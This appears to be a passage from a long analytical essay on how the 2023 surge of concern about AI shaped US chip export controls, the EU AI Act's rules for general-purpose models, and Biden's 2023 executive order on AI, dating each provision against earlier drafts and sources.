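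Someone who fears losing control of AI might support the chip controls to buy time, because if American companies are far ahead, they can slow down for safety without China overtaking them. Officials with that motive could have written exactly the same rule. A memo containing this argument would be direct evidence of the motive, but no such memo is public, and none of the officials whom The Wire China quotes gives this reason.

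The fears can also conflict. Transformer argues that talk of a race has damaged the prospects for international cooperation on AI safety. The article also describes Open Philanthropy's links to the race narrative, and that part is more credible because Transformer was willing to publish it even though the foundation is its main funder.

Earlier concern about AI risk therefore probably affected the controls, mainly because people who were worried funded CSET and spread the belief that AI would soon be very powerful. The officials who held that belief seem to have used it to argue for beating China, so it would be a mistake to describe the controls as an attempt to make AI safer.

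The effect probably differs between parts of the rule. Trump's officials had already begun restricting chipmaking machines, and before Biden took office, his staff had instructions to continue that work, so some tighter restriction on machines by the end of 2024 was very likely even without anyone from CSET. The ban on AI chips extended that plan, according to The Wire China. It was also the part of the rule that depended most on the belief that AI would be decisive. Without the CSET group, a chip ban covering all of China by October 2022 looks doubtful, although other officials might have proposed one after ChatGPT's release.

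### Why October 2022

The United States was already planning the controls by the end of 2021. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party that year why the United States shouldn't use the foreign direct product rule against Russia, since it was planning to use the rule against China. Russia had massed troops on Ukraine's border, and the United States applied the rule to Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022. The Russian controls came into force first, but the plan for China helped inspire them.

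Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip, which was about to enter full production. They also didn't want to wait for talks with Japan and the Netherlands about joint controls, which were going slowly.

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island and sending almost two hundred aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone in a week. Later that month the Biden administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. A former official said that China's reaction created an "enabling environment" and made work on the controls more urgent, but that the controls were not a direct response to it. Biden had approved the policy before Pelosi's visit, so the visit can't have caused it, though it may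 have moved the date by weeks or months.

Japan and the Netherlands agreed to adopt similar controls in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The three governments had already been negotiating for months, and The Wire China reports that the talks sped up after the United States imposed its controls alone. That history is a much simpler explanation for the agreement than the surge, though the timing makes the surge a possible cause.

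### The rules that came later

The Biden administration revised the controls several times after ChatGPT's release, so the surge could have influenced each revision. The table draws on The Wire China and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from 2022 to 2024.

| Rule | Main changes | Gap that officials wanted to close |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Dropped the limit on communication speed; covered less powerful chips; extended restrictions to 43 more countries | Nvidia had designed slower-communicating chips for China, the A800 and H800; Chinese companies could buy through foreign subsidiaries |
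| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made chipmaking machines; added 140 companies to the trade blacklist | Earlier rules had overlooked memory; American firms' overseas factories could still supply China |
| January 2025 ("AI diffusion" rule) | Controlled sales of AI chips worldwide; for the first time controlled the weights of some AI models | Chips might reach China through countries such as the United Arab Emirates |

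#### October 2023

The surge did not cause the October 2023 rule, although BIS published it two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. Nearly every change addressed a specific weakness in the 2022 rule. For example, Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, below the 2022 limit of 600, but were otherwise still very useful for AI. When BIS issued the 2022 rule, it also asked for comments on whether to broaden the controls, so some revision was coming even without the surge.

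The surge could still have made the revision stricter. The Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, and the White House and three other departments refused. Transformer writes that key officials grew more concerned about general AI after ChatGPT's release, which might have made them stricter. In June 2023, Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China in the AI race* described the planned expansion as a way to keep Chinese AI companies behind.

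But there was also other pressure to tighten the controls. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than the controls were supposed to allow, and Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was accusing BIS of putting companies' profits before national security. The public accounts don't show which of these changed anyone's mind. ChatGPT may also have made the loophole more important by increasing demand for AI chips in China, where Nvidia's revenue almost tripled between 2022 and 2024. That would be an effect of the capability shock, and there is no sign that warnings about extinction affected the rule.

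#### December 2024

The new restriction on memory came from a better understanding of how AI chips work, not from a new danger. A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, and high-bandwidth memory supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* explains that Nvidia had already designed the H20, another chip for China, to stay within the 2023 limits while using the best memory available.

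The H20 went on sale in early 2024, and the Biden administration never banned it. According to ChinaTalk, officials disagreed and ran out of time. If the whole government had been driven mainly by fear of a Chinese lead in general AI, we would expect a faster response. The officials with that fear had to win arguments against others who cared more about American companies' sales.

#### January 2025

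The diffusion rule did much more than close loopholes. A few weeks before it appeared, Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported that the administration might cap chip sales to countries worldwide, especially in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. One reason for the rule was smuggling. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on it, recalled that both parties then saw the diversion of technology to China as the biggest risk. But a worldwide system also gave the US government some control over where companies could build the largest AI data centres.

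The control on model weights was new. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists nine changes, and none of them concerns weights. Transformer mistakenly lists weights among the items restricted in October 2022, an error that makes this concern appear older than ChatGPT.

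The 2025 control applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same compute threshold Biden used in his October 2023 executive order. This is the clearest evidence that the surge influenced any of the chip rules, because the threshold came from a policy written during the surge.

The control did not cover models whose developers had published their weights. Anyone can download these models, so someone mainly worried about terrorists misusing AI would worry about them most. The exemption makes more sense if the aim was to stop China from obtaining America's best secret models, but it is only weak evidence of that aim because export law generally doesn't cover published information anyway.

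### What Trump kept and what he loosened

The diffusion rule had almost no effect, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had argued that the rule stopped American companies from selling to legitimate customers abroad. Rescinding the rule also removed its control on model weights.

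Trump first tightened and then loosened controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration banned sales of the H20, which Biden's administration had allowed. In August it reversed the ban in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump decided to license sales of certain more advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called this a significant reversal of Biden's policy of keeping as large a lead as possible.

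Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the case against these sales depends on superintelligence being near. If it is decades away, the controls mainly deprive American companies of their largest foreign market. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that general AI is near, including Sriram Krishnan, who has called it a distraction.

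So officials who expected general AI to arrive soon tightened the controls, and their successors, who didn't expect this, loosened them. That is some evidence that the expectation influenced policy under Biden. But Trump wanted rare earth minerals from China, Nvidia's chief executive could appeal to him directly, and Trump had closed the National Security Council directorate that designed the original controls. Any of these might have led him to loosen the controls even if his advisers had shared Chhabra's view of AI.

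## The EU AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no rules for companies that merely build general-purpose AI models, but the law the EU adopted in 2024 has a chapter on them. Its strictest duties apply to companies whose models were trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold negotiators settled on only in the last days of the talks. To judge how much of the chapter came from the surge, we have to date each provision and find out why negotiators added it.

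The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, and the European Parliament each decide what they want to change, and then all three negotiate a final text in meetings called trilogues. Countries take turns chairing the Council for six months, and the chair drafts its compromise texts. Many of these drafts are now public, so we have unusually good evidence of when each clause of the AI Act appeared.

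### Drafts from before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have regulated AI according to its use. A company selling a program to screen job applicants would have had strict duties, because hiring was on a list of high-risk uses. A company selling a spam filter would have had almost none. A company that released a large language model without a particular use in mind would have had no duties under the high-risk rules.

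Some people noticed this early. Stuart Russell, who advised the Commission and later signed the pause letter, recalled in Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* that he had sent back 20 pages of comments on a draft. He complained that the law would ignore anything missing from its list, which meant most AI systems. Risto Uuk (2026), the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the institute raised the same problem in a public consultation in August 2021.

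Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, proposed writing this gap into the Act. Under its compromise text of 29 November, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), releasing a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any of the Act's duties. Those duties would fall on whoever adapted the system for a high-risk use. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told the New Statesman that this "dumped all the effort and liability" on small companies that probably could not see inside the model or fix it.

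France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed the policy. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, deleted the Slovenian article and placed duties on the provider of any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. The provider would have to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documents for ten years, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. It would also have to give other companies the information they needed to build high-risk products on the system. The duties covered open-source systems but exempted small and medium-sized companies.

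The French definition gave answering questions as an example of a general-purpose function, so it would have covered ChatGPT. OpenAI could still have avoided the duties by forbidding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

The New Statesman attributes the French reversal to the backlash against the Slovenian text. The French drafters justified the reversal as a fair division of responsibility between companies that build AI systems and companies that use them. Neither reason has much to do with catastrophic risk from AI. Software companies disliked the change from the start. In September 2022 the trade group BSA and other industry associations published *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, which called the French proposal a "fundamental departure" from the Act's original objective.

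The Council adopted its official position, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, but it can't have shaped the text ministers approved, which was dated 25 November. The Council kept duties for providers of general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses, and let the Commission adjust those duties later through secondary rules, so providers would have had to wait to find out exactly what they had to do.

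These drafts show that all the member states had agreed to bring large general models within the scope of the Act, in a vaguer form, before they could have seen the effects of ChatGPT. This contradicts the common account, found in *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* (Pouget, 2023), that the EU did so in response to ChatGPT.

### Drafts from after ChatGPT

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its version of the law directly set out duties for providers of foundation models, which would apply before anyone had built the model into a product. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to test and document their models. Providers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

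Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call Parliament's draft the first to take full account of the new general-purpose systems. They cite Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of the negotiators, who said Parliament wanted developers to deal with problems such as language bias early, whatever the model was eventually used for. The draft did not place extra duties on the most powerful models.

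That idea had appeared by the autumn. *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 17 October from the Council of the EU, which Spain then chaired, suggested a separate level for "very capable" foundation models. All providers of foundation models would document and evaluate them. Providers of very capable ones would also face regular testing by approved outsiders and checks by independent auditors. Since nobody could yet measure a model's capabilities reliably, the note proposed using the amount of computation used in training instead, with a threshold set to match the best models expected in 2024 or 2025. A third set of duties would apply to general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million other users.

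Six weeks later the proposal was much weaker. A second Council of the EU note, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) and dated 28 November, called its obligations "very limited". It no longer included outside testers and auditors. The upper level was now called models with "systemic risk", and the threshold for this level was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Providers of these models would assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack. They could show compliance by following a code of practice.

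By 6 December some of the stricter rules were back. A negotiating draft from that day, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), lowered the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>. It also required providers above the threshold to do adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Negotiators reached a political agreement two days later.

Under the November threshold, the law would probably not have presumed systemic risk in any model then on sale. The lower December threshold covered GPT-4, which outside researchers estimate OpenAI trained with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

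The drafts also help to trace the source of the compute threshold. Europe did not get the idea from President Biden's executive order, which he signed on 30 October, thirteen days after the first Spanish note. Both governments may have used the same studies, since the note cites "very recent research". But negotiators may have copied the order's figure of 10<sup>26</sup>. Pouget suggested on 1 November that the EU could borrow the order's definitions, and the next draft used the same figure, although a match on a round number is weak evidence of copying.

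The table sorts the main provisions of the final Act by whether they were in the drafts on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release.

| Provision in the final Act | Before ChatGPT | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information to companies that build on the model | Yes, to help them make high-risk products | Extended to all general-purpose models |
| Technical documentation | Yes, for systems with possible high-risk uses | Extended to all general-purpose models, with exceptions for open source |
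| Assessing and reducing risks | Yes, for systems with possible high-risk uses | Limited to models with systemic risk, but covering society-wide dangers |
| Cybersecurity | Yes, for systems with possible high-risk uses | Limited to models with systemic risk, but covering the hardware too |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | No | New |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | New |
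| Reporting serious incidents | Only for high-risk systems | New for models with systemic risk |
| Systemic-risk level and compute threshold | No | New |
| Code of practice as a way to comply | No | New |
| AI Office in the Commission to enforce the rules | No | New |

Most of the rules for the largest models are therefore new. For ordinary general-purpose models, the French draft of May 2022 was stricter in some respects than the final Act. It required risk management and checks on training data wherever a high-risk use was possible, while the final Act mainly requires documentation and respect for copyright. After ChatGPT's release, the negotiators tightened the rules for a few companies and loosened them for many others.

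### What the MEPs' letter proves

A provision added after November 2022 could still have had a cause other than ChatGPT. The best public evidence of what legislators were thinking is *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), signed by twelve members who were all working on the AI Act. They included Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, and most of their counterparts from other parties. The Hindu's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) dates the call to 17 April, less than four weeks after the pause letter.

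The twelve promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. They said that the arrival of powerful AI, the public's access to it and its rapid improvement over the previous year had made them reflect on their work. They shared some of the pause letter's concerns and disagreed with some of its "more alarmist statements", but agreed with what they took to be its core message, that AI needed significant political attention.

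This is fairly strong evidence that the capability shock influenced Parliament. The signatories had the power to write the rules they were promising, and they made the promise before anyone knew how the Act would turn out. They also admitted that policymakers around the world had failed to anticipate the speed of progress, which politicians don't usually volunteer. This fits the view that Tudorache credited ChatGPT with changing the Act.

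It is much weaker evidence for the influence of the pause letter. Politicians replying to a famous letter will want to seem to take it seriously. Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech* reported that Tudorache called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that the subject needed serious attention. The word "another" suggests that he already thought so.

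Earlier drafting supports that reading. In February 2023 Benifei and Tudorache had proposed adding programs that write complex text without human oversight to the list of high-risk uses. On 14 March, eight days before the pause letter, they circulated draft duties for providers of general-purpose AI. The letter therefore could not have given Parliament the idea of regulating these providers. It could still have made the negotiators bolder or helped them win over reluctant colleagues.

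SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reports that the MEPs wrote their letter after a group of prominent AI experts had already called on the EU to widen its rules. On 28 April, eleven days after the letter, Parliament's political groups reached a provisional deal that focused mainly on foundation models, according to European Newsroom's *Regulating the unknown*. That is very little time for parties from left to right to agree on new rules, so the letter probably announced a decision that the main negotiators had largely made.

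### Claims by campaigners

According to Uuk, ChatGPT made an already known gap in the Commission's proposal "politically impossible to ignore". He has an interest in the question, since his employer, the Future of Life Institute, organised the pause letter and lobbied on these clauses, and his biography credits him with helping to shape them. His account also flatters both experts and legislators, because it credits experts with seeing the problem early and legislators with eventually listening.

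The Slovenian and French drafts confirm the first half of Uuk's claim by showing that governments knew about general-purpose AI in 2021 and 2022, regardless of what the institute did. But Uuk describes the Slovenian draft too favorably. He says it suggested that these systems might need their own treatment, without mentioning that the treatment was an exemption.

The second half is an exaggeration, because the Council had spent much of 2022 arguing about how to fill the gap. Without ChatGPT, the Act would very probably still have put some duties on providers of general-purpose AI and left the details to the Commission. It is much less likely that the Act would have had an upper level for the most powerful models, and least likely that the negotiators would have finished one by the end of 2023.

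It is also hard to tell what the institute's own lobbying achieved. In a paper for the trilogues, which Gstrein and colleagues cite, Uuk and a colleague recommended treating foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI. The final Act drops the separate categories and refers only to general-purpose AI. But the Council had been using that term since 2021, so negotiators had an obvious reason to choose it regardless of the paper.

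Concern about catastrophe did enter the text. In the draft of 6 December, a recital (an explanatory passage) lists the dangers to which "international approaches" have drawn attention, including loss of control over AI, help with making biological and chemical weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list follows the G7's code of conduct of 30 October almost phrase by phrase. It even repeats an odd remark about a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, which is strong evidence that the drafters copied it. The final Act kept the list.

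So warnings about catastrophe reached the Act at least partly through other governments, which had listened to campaigners and AI companies during 2023. The October note had described systemic risk in milder terms, as a danger to life, public health or the democratic process. A recital creates no duties, but regulators use it to interpret the duties in the articles, so the list affects which dangers a company has to assess.

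ControlAI, a campaign group that warns about superintelligence, makes the bolder claim in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* that it "defeated" a last-minute exemption for foundation models in November and December 2023. The threat of an exemption was real, since France, Germany and Italy had proposed in mid-November to replace binding duties with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties.

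But the Spanish drafts of 28 November and 6 December both kept binding duties on providers, as the October note had, so they don't show that the exemption was on course to pass until campaigners stopped it. Parliament, whose consent the Act needed, had voted for stricter duties in June. ControlAI offers no evidence that its campaign changed any negotiator's position, and a group in its place would claim success whether or not it had made a difference. The exemption would most likely have failed without the campaign. The campaign could have contributed to the tougher terms that negotiators added in the last week, but ControlAI doesn't claim this and there is no public evidence that it did.

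### The opposition of France, Germany and Italy

France led the resistance in 2023, although it had drafted the first duties for general-purpose AI in 2022. One change was that it now had a company to protect. Three researchers founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023, and within two months it had raised €105 million. Cédric O, who was France's digital minister when it drafted the duties, became an adviser to Mistral and argued publicly against strict rules for foundation models. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which was founded in 2019 but announced more than $500 million in new funding in November 2023.

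*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang Zijian, 2025), an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, uses process tracing to explain why the EU softened its position. Wang Zijian argues that legislators withstood intense lobbying from large American companies such as Google and Microsoft until June 2023. Then Mistral and Aleph Alpha joined the lobbying, won over their own governments, and got many of the strict provisions removed. Wang Zijian argues that the smaller companies succeeded because they had access to national ministers, officials found their information more credible, and they shared the EU's wish for technological independence.

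The timing is consistent with the three governments' objections having led to the change, since the outside testers and auditors disappeared from the drafts between 17 October and 28 November, when the governments made those objections public. Pouget reported in the middle of that period that some member states were worried about the effect on Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

However, the June and December texts are not directly comparable, because the June text was Parliament's own position, while the December text also needed the governments' consent. The Council had never supported duties as detailed as Parliament's, and had adopted its vaguer version before Mistral existed. Some softening was therefore likely in any case, because the two sides had to compromise. Italy also weakens the explanation, because it joined the opposition despite having no company comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha.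 Gstrein and colleagues also list Spain among the countries that challenged Parliament's position.

Whether the rules became weaker depends on the starting point. The final Act is weaker for most models than Parliament's position of June 2023, but much stricter for all models than the Commission's proposal of 2021. The 2021 proposal is the better guide to what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Wang Zijian describes the final rules as encouraging most providers merely to regulate themselves, but this is an overstatement because the duties on documentation and copyright are binding.

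ChatGPT also strengthened the opposition to stricter rules. Investors would probably not have put so much money into new European language-model companies in 2023 if ChatGPT had not shown that the technology could be popular. Without those companies, France would have had less reason to abandon its own policy. The jump in AI capabilities therefore led Parliament to write stricter rules but also gave some governments a reason to resist them. The final rules for the most powerful models are stricter than the Council's position of December 2022, so for those models the pressure for stricter rules seems to have outweighed the resistance.

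Pouget reported that people in Europe saw the demand for stronger requirements as coming from dominant American AI companies that wanted to keep out competitors. If officials in Paris and Berlin saw Sam Altman's call for licences and the extinction statement that way, some of the best-known warnings of 2023 may have made them less willing to support regulation. Biden's order probably helped supporters of strict rules by reassuring European governments that the United States would also restrict its own companies.

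#### Whether the Act itself was in danger

Most explanations of why the EU has an AI law do not involve ChatGPT. Ronit Justo-Hanani published a process-tracing study of the EU's digital reforms in *Policy Sciences* in early 2022, so hindsight about ChatGPT can't have influenced it. According to Wang Zijian's summary, the study followed reforms from 2017 onwards and found that competing economic interests, the structure of the EU's institutions and domestic preferences jointly shaped them. All three would still have existed if OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year later.

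ChatGPT may have nearly prevented the Act. In *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*, David Haber (2024) wrote that generative AI left the legislation "hanging on by a thread" because policymakers were split over whether to keep a narrow law or take on the new technology. Haber runs Lakera, an AI security company, and an adviser's account of a dramatic rescue deserves some suspicion. But Pouget also warned at the time that if the talks ran past the end of the year, the European elections could delay the Act until late 2024.

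The negotiators disagreed about more than general-purpose AI. The October note records that the trilogue earlier that month had ended without agreement on how to classify high-risk systems, which uses to list, or what the Act should cover. They were also far apart on police use of facial recognition. If the talks had collapsed in December, it would have been hard to blame ChatGPT alone. The Act would probably have come back after the elections, so ChatGPT mainly put its timing at risk.

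Haber also calls the rules on generative AI a "comparatively small addendum" to a law still mostly about its original subject. The surge had little effect on most of the Act's text, including its bans on certain uses of AI and its long list of duties for high-risk systems.

### What applies now

The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Companies have until August 2027 to meet the duties for models that were on the market before August 2025.

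The code of practice that the negotiators left for later came out in July 2025. According to Uuk, nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft it, and more than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it obeys the law. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, had more than 125 staff by July 2026.

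The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package known as the digital omnibus, which took effect on 27 July ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). The package postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

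The governments also used the negotiations to reconsider the AI Office's powers. A mandate from the Council of the EU (2026) covered how to divide responsibility between the Office and national authorities when one company makes both a model and the product built on it. An earlier draft would have required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had reasonable suspicion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the next version only allowed it to do so.

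The postponement has widened the gap between the start dates of the Act's two main parts from one year to more than two. The rules for general-purpose models, most of which negotiators wrote after ChatGPT's release, were always due to apply before most of the rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed in 2021.

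## The 2023 US executive order on AI

President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, contains many separate policies. Stanford HAI's analysis *By the Numbers* counts 150 requirements in it, on subjects as different as bioweapons and visas. The surge may have caused some of these and had nothing to do with others, so it makes more sense to ask what caused individual policies than what caused the order as a whole.

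### Where each provision came from

The table lists nine provisions, each with the closest federal policy from before ChatGPT's release. A provision counts as pre-existing if the government was already committed to roughly the same thing, as expanded if Biden added something substantial to an earlier policy, and as new if no earlier federal policy served the same purpose. Proposals from outside government don't count as earlier policy, because officials ignore most of them. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency.

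| Provision | Closest federal policy before ChatGPT | Class | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None | New | A 2022 White House draft with a similar duty |
| Cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Executive Order 13984 (January 2021), on checking foreign customers' identities | Expanded | An earlier Commerce Department draft that already covered AI training |
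| NIST guidance on testing AI and managing its risks | AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress required in January 2021 | Expanded | A 2022 NIST plan for guidance on generative AI |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Voluntary guidance for suppliers (2010), under revision in 2022 | Expanded | A 2022 plan to make screening a condition of research grants |
| Pilot of a national AI research resource | Task force that Congress required in January 2021 | Pre-existing | Evidence that nobody planned to build it until 2023 |
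| Civil rights protections | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022), which was not binding | Expanded | A 2022 plan to give agencies the same instructions |
| Federal agencies' own use of AI | Executive Order 13960 and a law on AI in government (both December 2020) | Expanded | A 2022 draft with the same safeguards |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Research on detecting fake images, under a law of December 2020 | New | An earlier federal plan for labelling standards |
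| Easier immigration for AI specialists | Visa changes for scientists and engineers (January 2022) | Pre-existing | A major change that no agency had planned before the surge |

Two of the nine requirements are new, five are expanded and two are pre-existing. They are not a random sample of the order's 150 requirements, so we can't use them to estimate what percentage of the order was new. A percentage would be misleading anyway, because making OpenAI hand over its test results matters much more than making a department write a report.

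Some precursors of the 2023 order had little to do with AI. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on his last full day in office, to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. The Commerce Department asked for comments on the idea in 2021 but still had no final rule two years later. Biden's order then added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with hacking. The surge of concern about AI could have caused that addition, but the government was already interested in who rents American servers.

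Health officials had been asking DNA suppliers to check their orders for dangerous sequences since 2010. Biden's main addition was to require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) justifies this requirement partly by the possibility that AI will make misuse of synthetic DNA much more likely.

The rules on agencies' own use of AI were partly overdue. The law of December 2020 required the White House budget office to tell agencies how to use AI, and Congress added to that duty in December 2022, in an act introduced in the Senate in 2021. Stanford Law School's *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order* cites Daniel Ho, a professor at the school, as noting that the federal government had struggled to carry out its previous orders on AI. Some guidance was therefore due even without ChatGPT, though it might have come later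 and required less.

The drafters said they were building on the Blueprint. On its own, that is weak evidence, because officials like to present new policies as continuations of their earlier ones. The date is stronger evidence, because the White House published the Blueprint eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. It had spent a year consulting on it, and the five principles already covered discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation.

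### What an ordinary AI order would have contained

Schiff's study of 63 federal documents from 2016 to 2020 gives some idea of what the government would have done without the surge. Most of the solutions in them were traditional, such as more research funding, better access to data, a larger skilled workforce and responses to military uses of AI. Privacy and transparency received a good deal of attention, often because officials thought people would buy more AI if they trusted it. Fairness, inequality and human rights received somewhat less. Many documents mentioned ethics in general terms without proposing a specific policy.

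Schiff suggests that officials found it easier to adopt ethical proposals that had a technical fix and did not threaten innovation. If that pattern held, we would expect an AI order to include the research resource, the immigration changes and provisions on agencies' own use of AI, but not a requirement that private companies report their most powerful models.

The study has a large gap as a baseline for 2023 because it stops at the end of 2020 and mostly covers Trump's presidency. Biden's officials cared more about civil rights, as the Blueprint shows, so the baseline should be adjusted to give civil rights more weight. Schiff finished revising the article in October 2022, before the surge, so hindsight is not a problem.

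### How Biden came to sign it

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work on the order. Politico interviewed him twice for a profile, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* (2023), which shows that he distrusted large technology companies long before ChatGPT. He had helped write California's 2018 privacy law, and in 2020 he co-wrote an essay that called for repealing the law shielding websites from liability for what their users post. Early in Biden's term he gave Tim Wu, a White House adviser on competition, a handwritten list of problems in technology policy, with AI as the last item.

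In 2022 Congress failed to pass a national privacy law. According to the profile, this persuaded people that Congress could not keep up with the internet, and technology policy moved towards the White House, which could act alone. So by the time ChatGPT appeared, Biden already had an aide who wanted to restrain the industry and a reason to do it by executive order.

In the spring of 2023, Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology to brief him. They said that tools like ChatGPT would soon be able to instantly exploit holes in computer code and copy a person's voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that generative AI would shake the foundations of American life.

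He evidently held that belief before they arrived. He had also helped set up the Center for Humane Technology in 2018, so he already knew the views of the briefers he chose. The meeting may have made him act faster, but the meeting happened partly because he was already concerned.

Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, report that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard about voice cloning that needed only three seconds of speech. Harris had used the same figure, and Harris's briefing may have reached Biden through Reed. But Microsoft had announced a program with that ability in January 2023, and the press covered it widely. Both could have learned the figure from the news, so it is poor evidence of contact between them.

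Boak and O'Brien write that Biden gave priority to labelling because of the danger of false images and sounds. This plausibly explains why the order included that provision, since labelling directly addresses that danger. It also means that ChatGPT was not the only cause, because the images and voices that alarmed Biden came from other programs.

Reed told Politico that the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". He said this as the order came out, when he had good reason to stress dangers that voters would recognise. His worry about scams can explain the labelling provision, but other worries must have shaped the order too, because its part on safety and security has far more about weapons, hacking and the testing of models than about fake content.

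#### A former president and a film

According to an NBC News report relayed by TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, Biden and Barack Obama discussed AI by phone in June 2023, and Obama then stayed in touch with Reed and two other senior officials about the order. The information came from aides to both men, who had reason to make the collaboration sound important. Obama may have made the order a higher priority, but the account does not connect him with any particular provision.

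The best-known story about the order is that Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed, who watched it with him, told Boak and O'Brien that the film gave Biden plenty of reasons to be concerned about AI if he had not been already. People have retold the story as if the film changed American policy.

The film can't have started the process, and Reed didn't claim that it did. The film came out in July 2023, the month the White House announced it was drafting an order, and Biden had been discussing the risks of AI with his science advisers since at least April.

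The film could have made Biden more determined, but Reed's story is weak evidence that it did, because an aide would enjoy telling it either way. Suppose we think there is a 5 percent chance that the film affected the order, and that Reed would tell the story with probability 0.5 if it had and 0.4 if it hadn't. Hearing the story then raises our estimate only to about 6 percent.

### The duty to report powerful models

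The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry and collect information about it for national defence. Biden used it to require companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

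Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The reporting threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

This was the order's sharpest break with earlier federal policy, and it can be traced publicly to RAND, a think tank that does a lot of research for the Pentagon. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had left the White House in 2022 to run RAND. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, his Senate testimony of 8 March 2023, Matheny asked officials to consider tracking where powerful AI hardware went and what people used it for. He testified six days before GPT-4's release and two weeks before the pause letter, so he can't have got the idea from the letter's request to track large pools of computing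 power.

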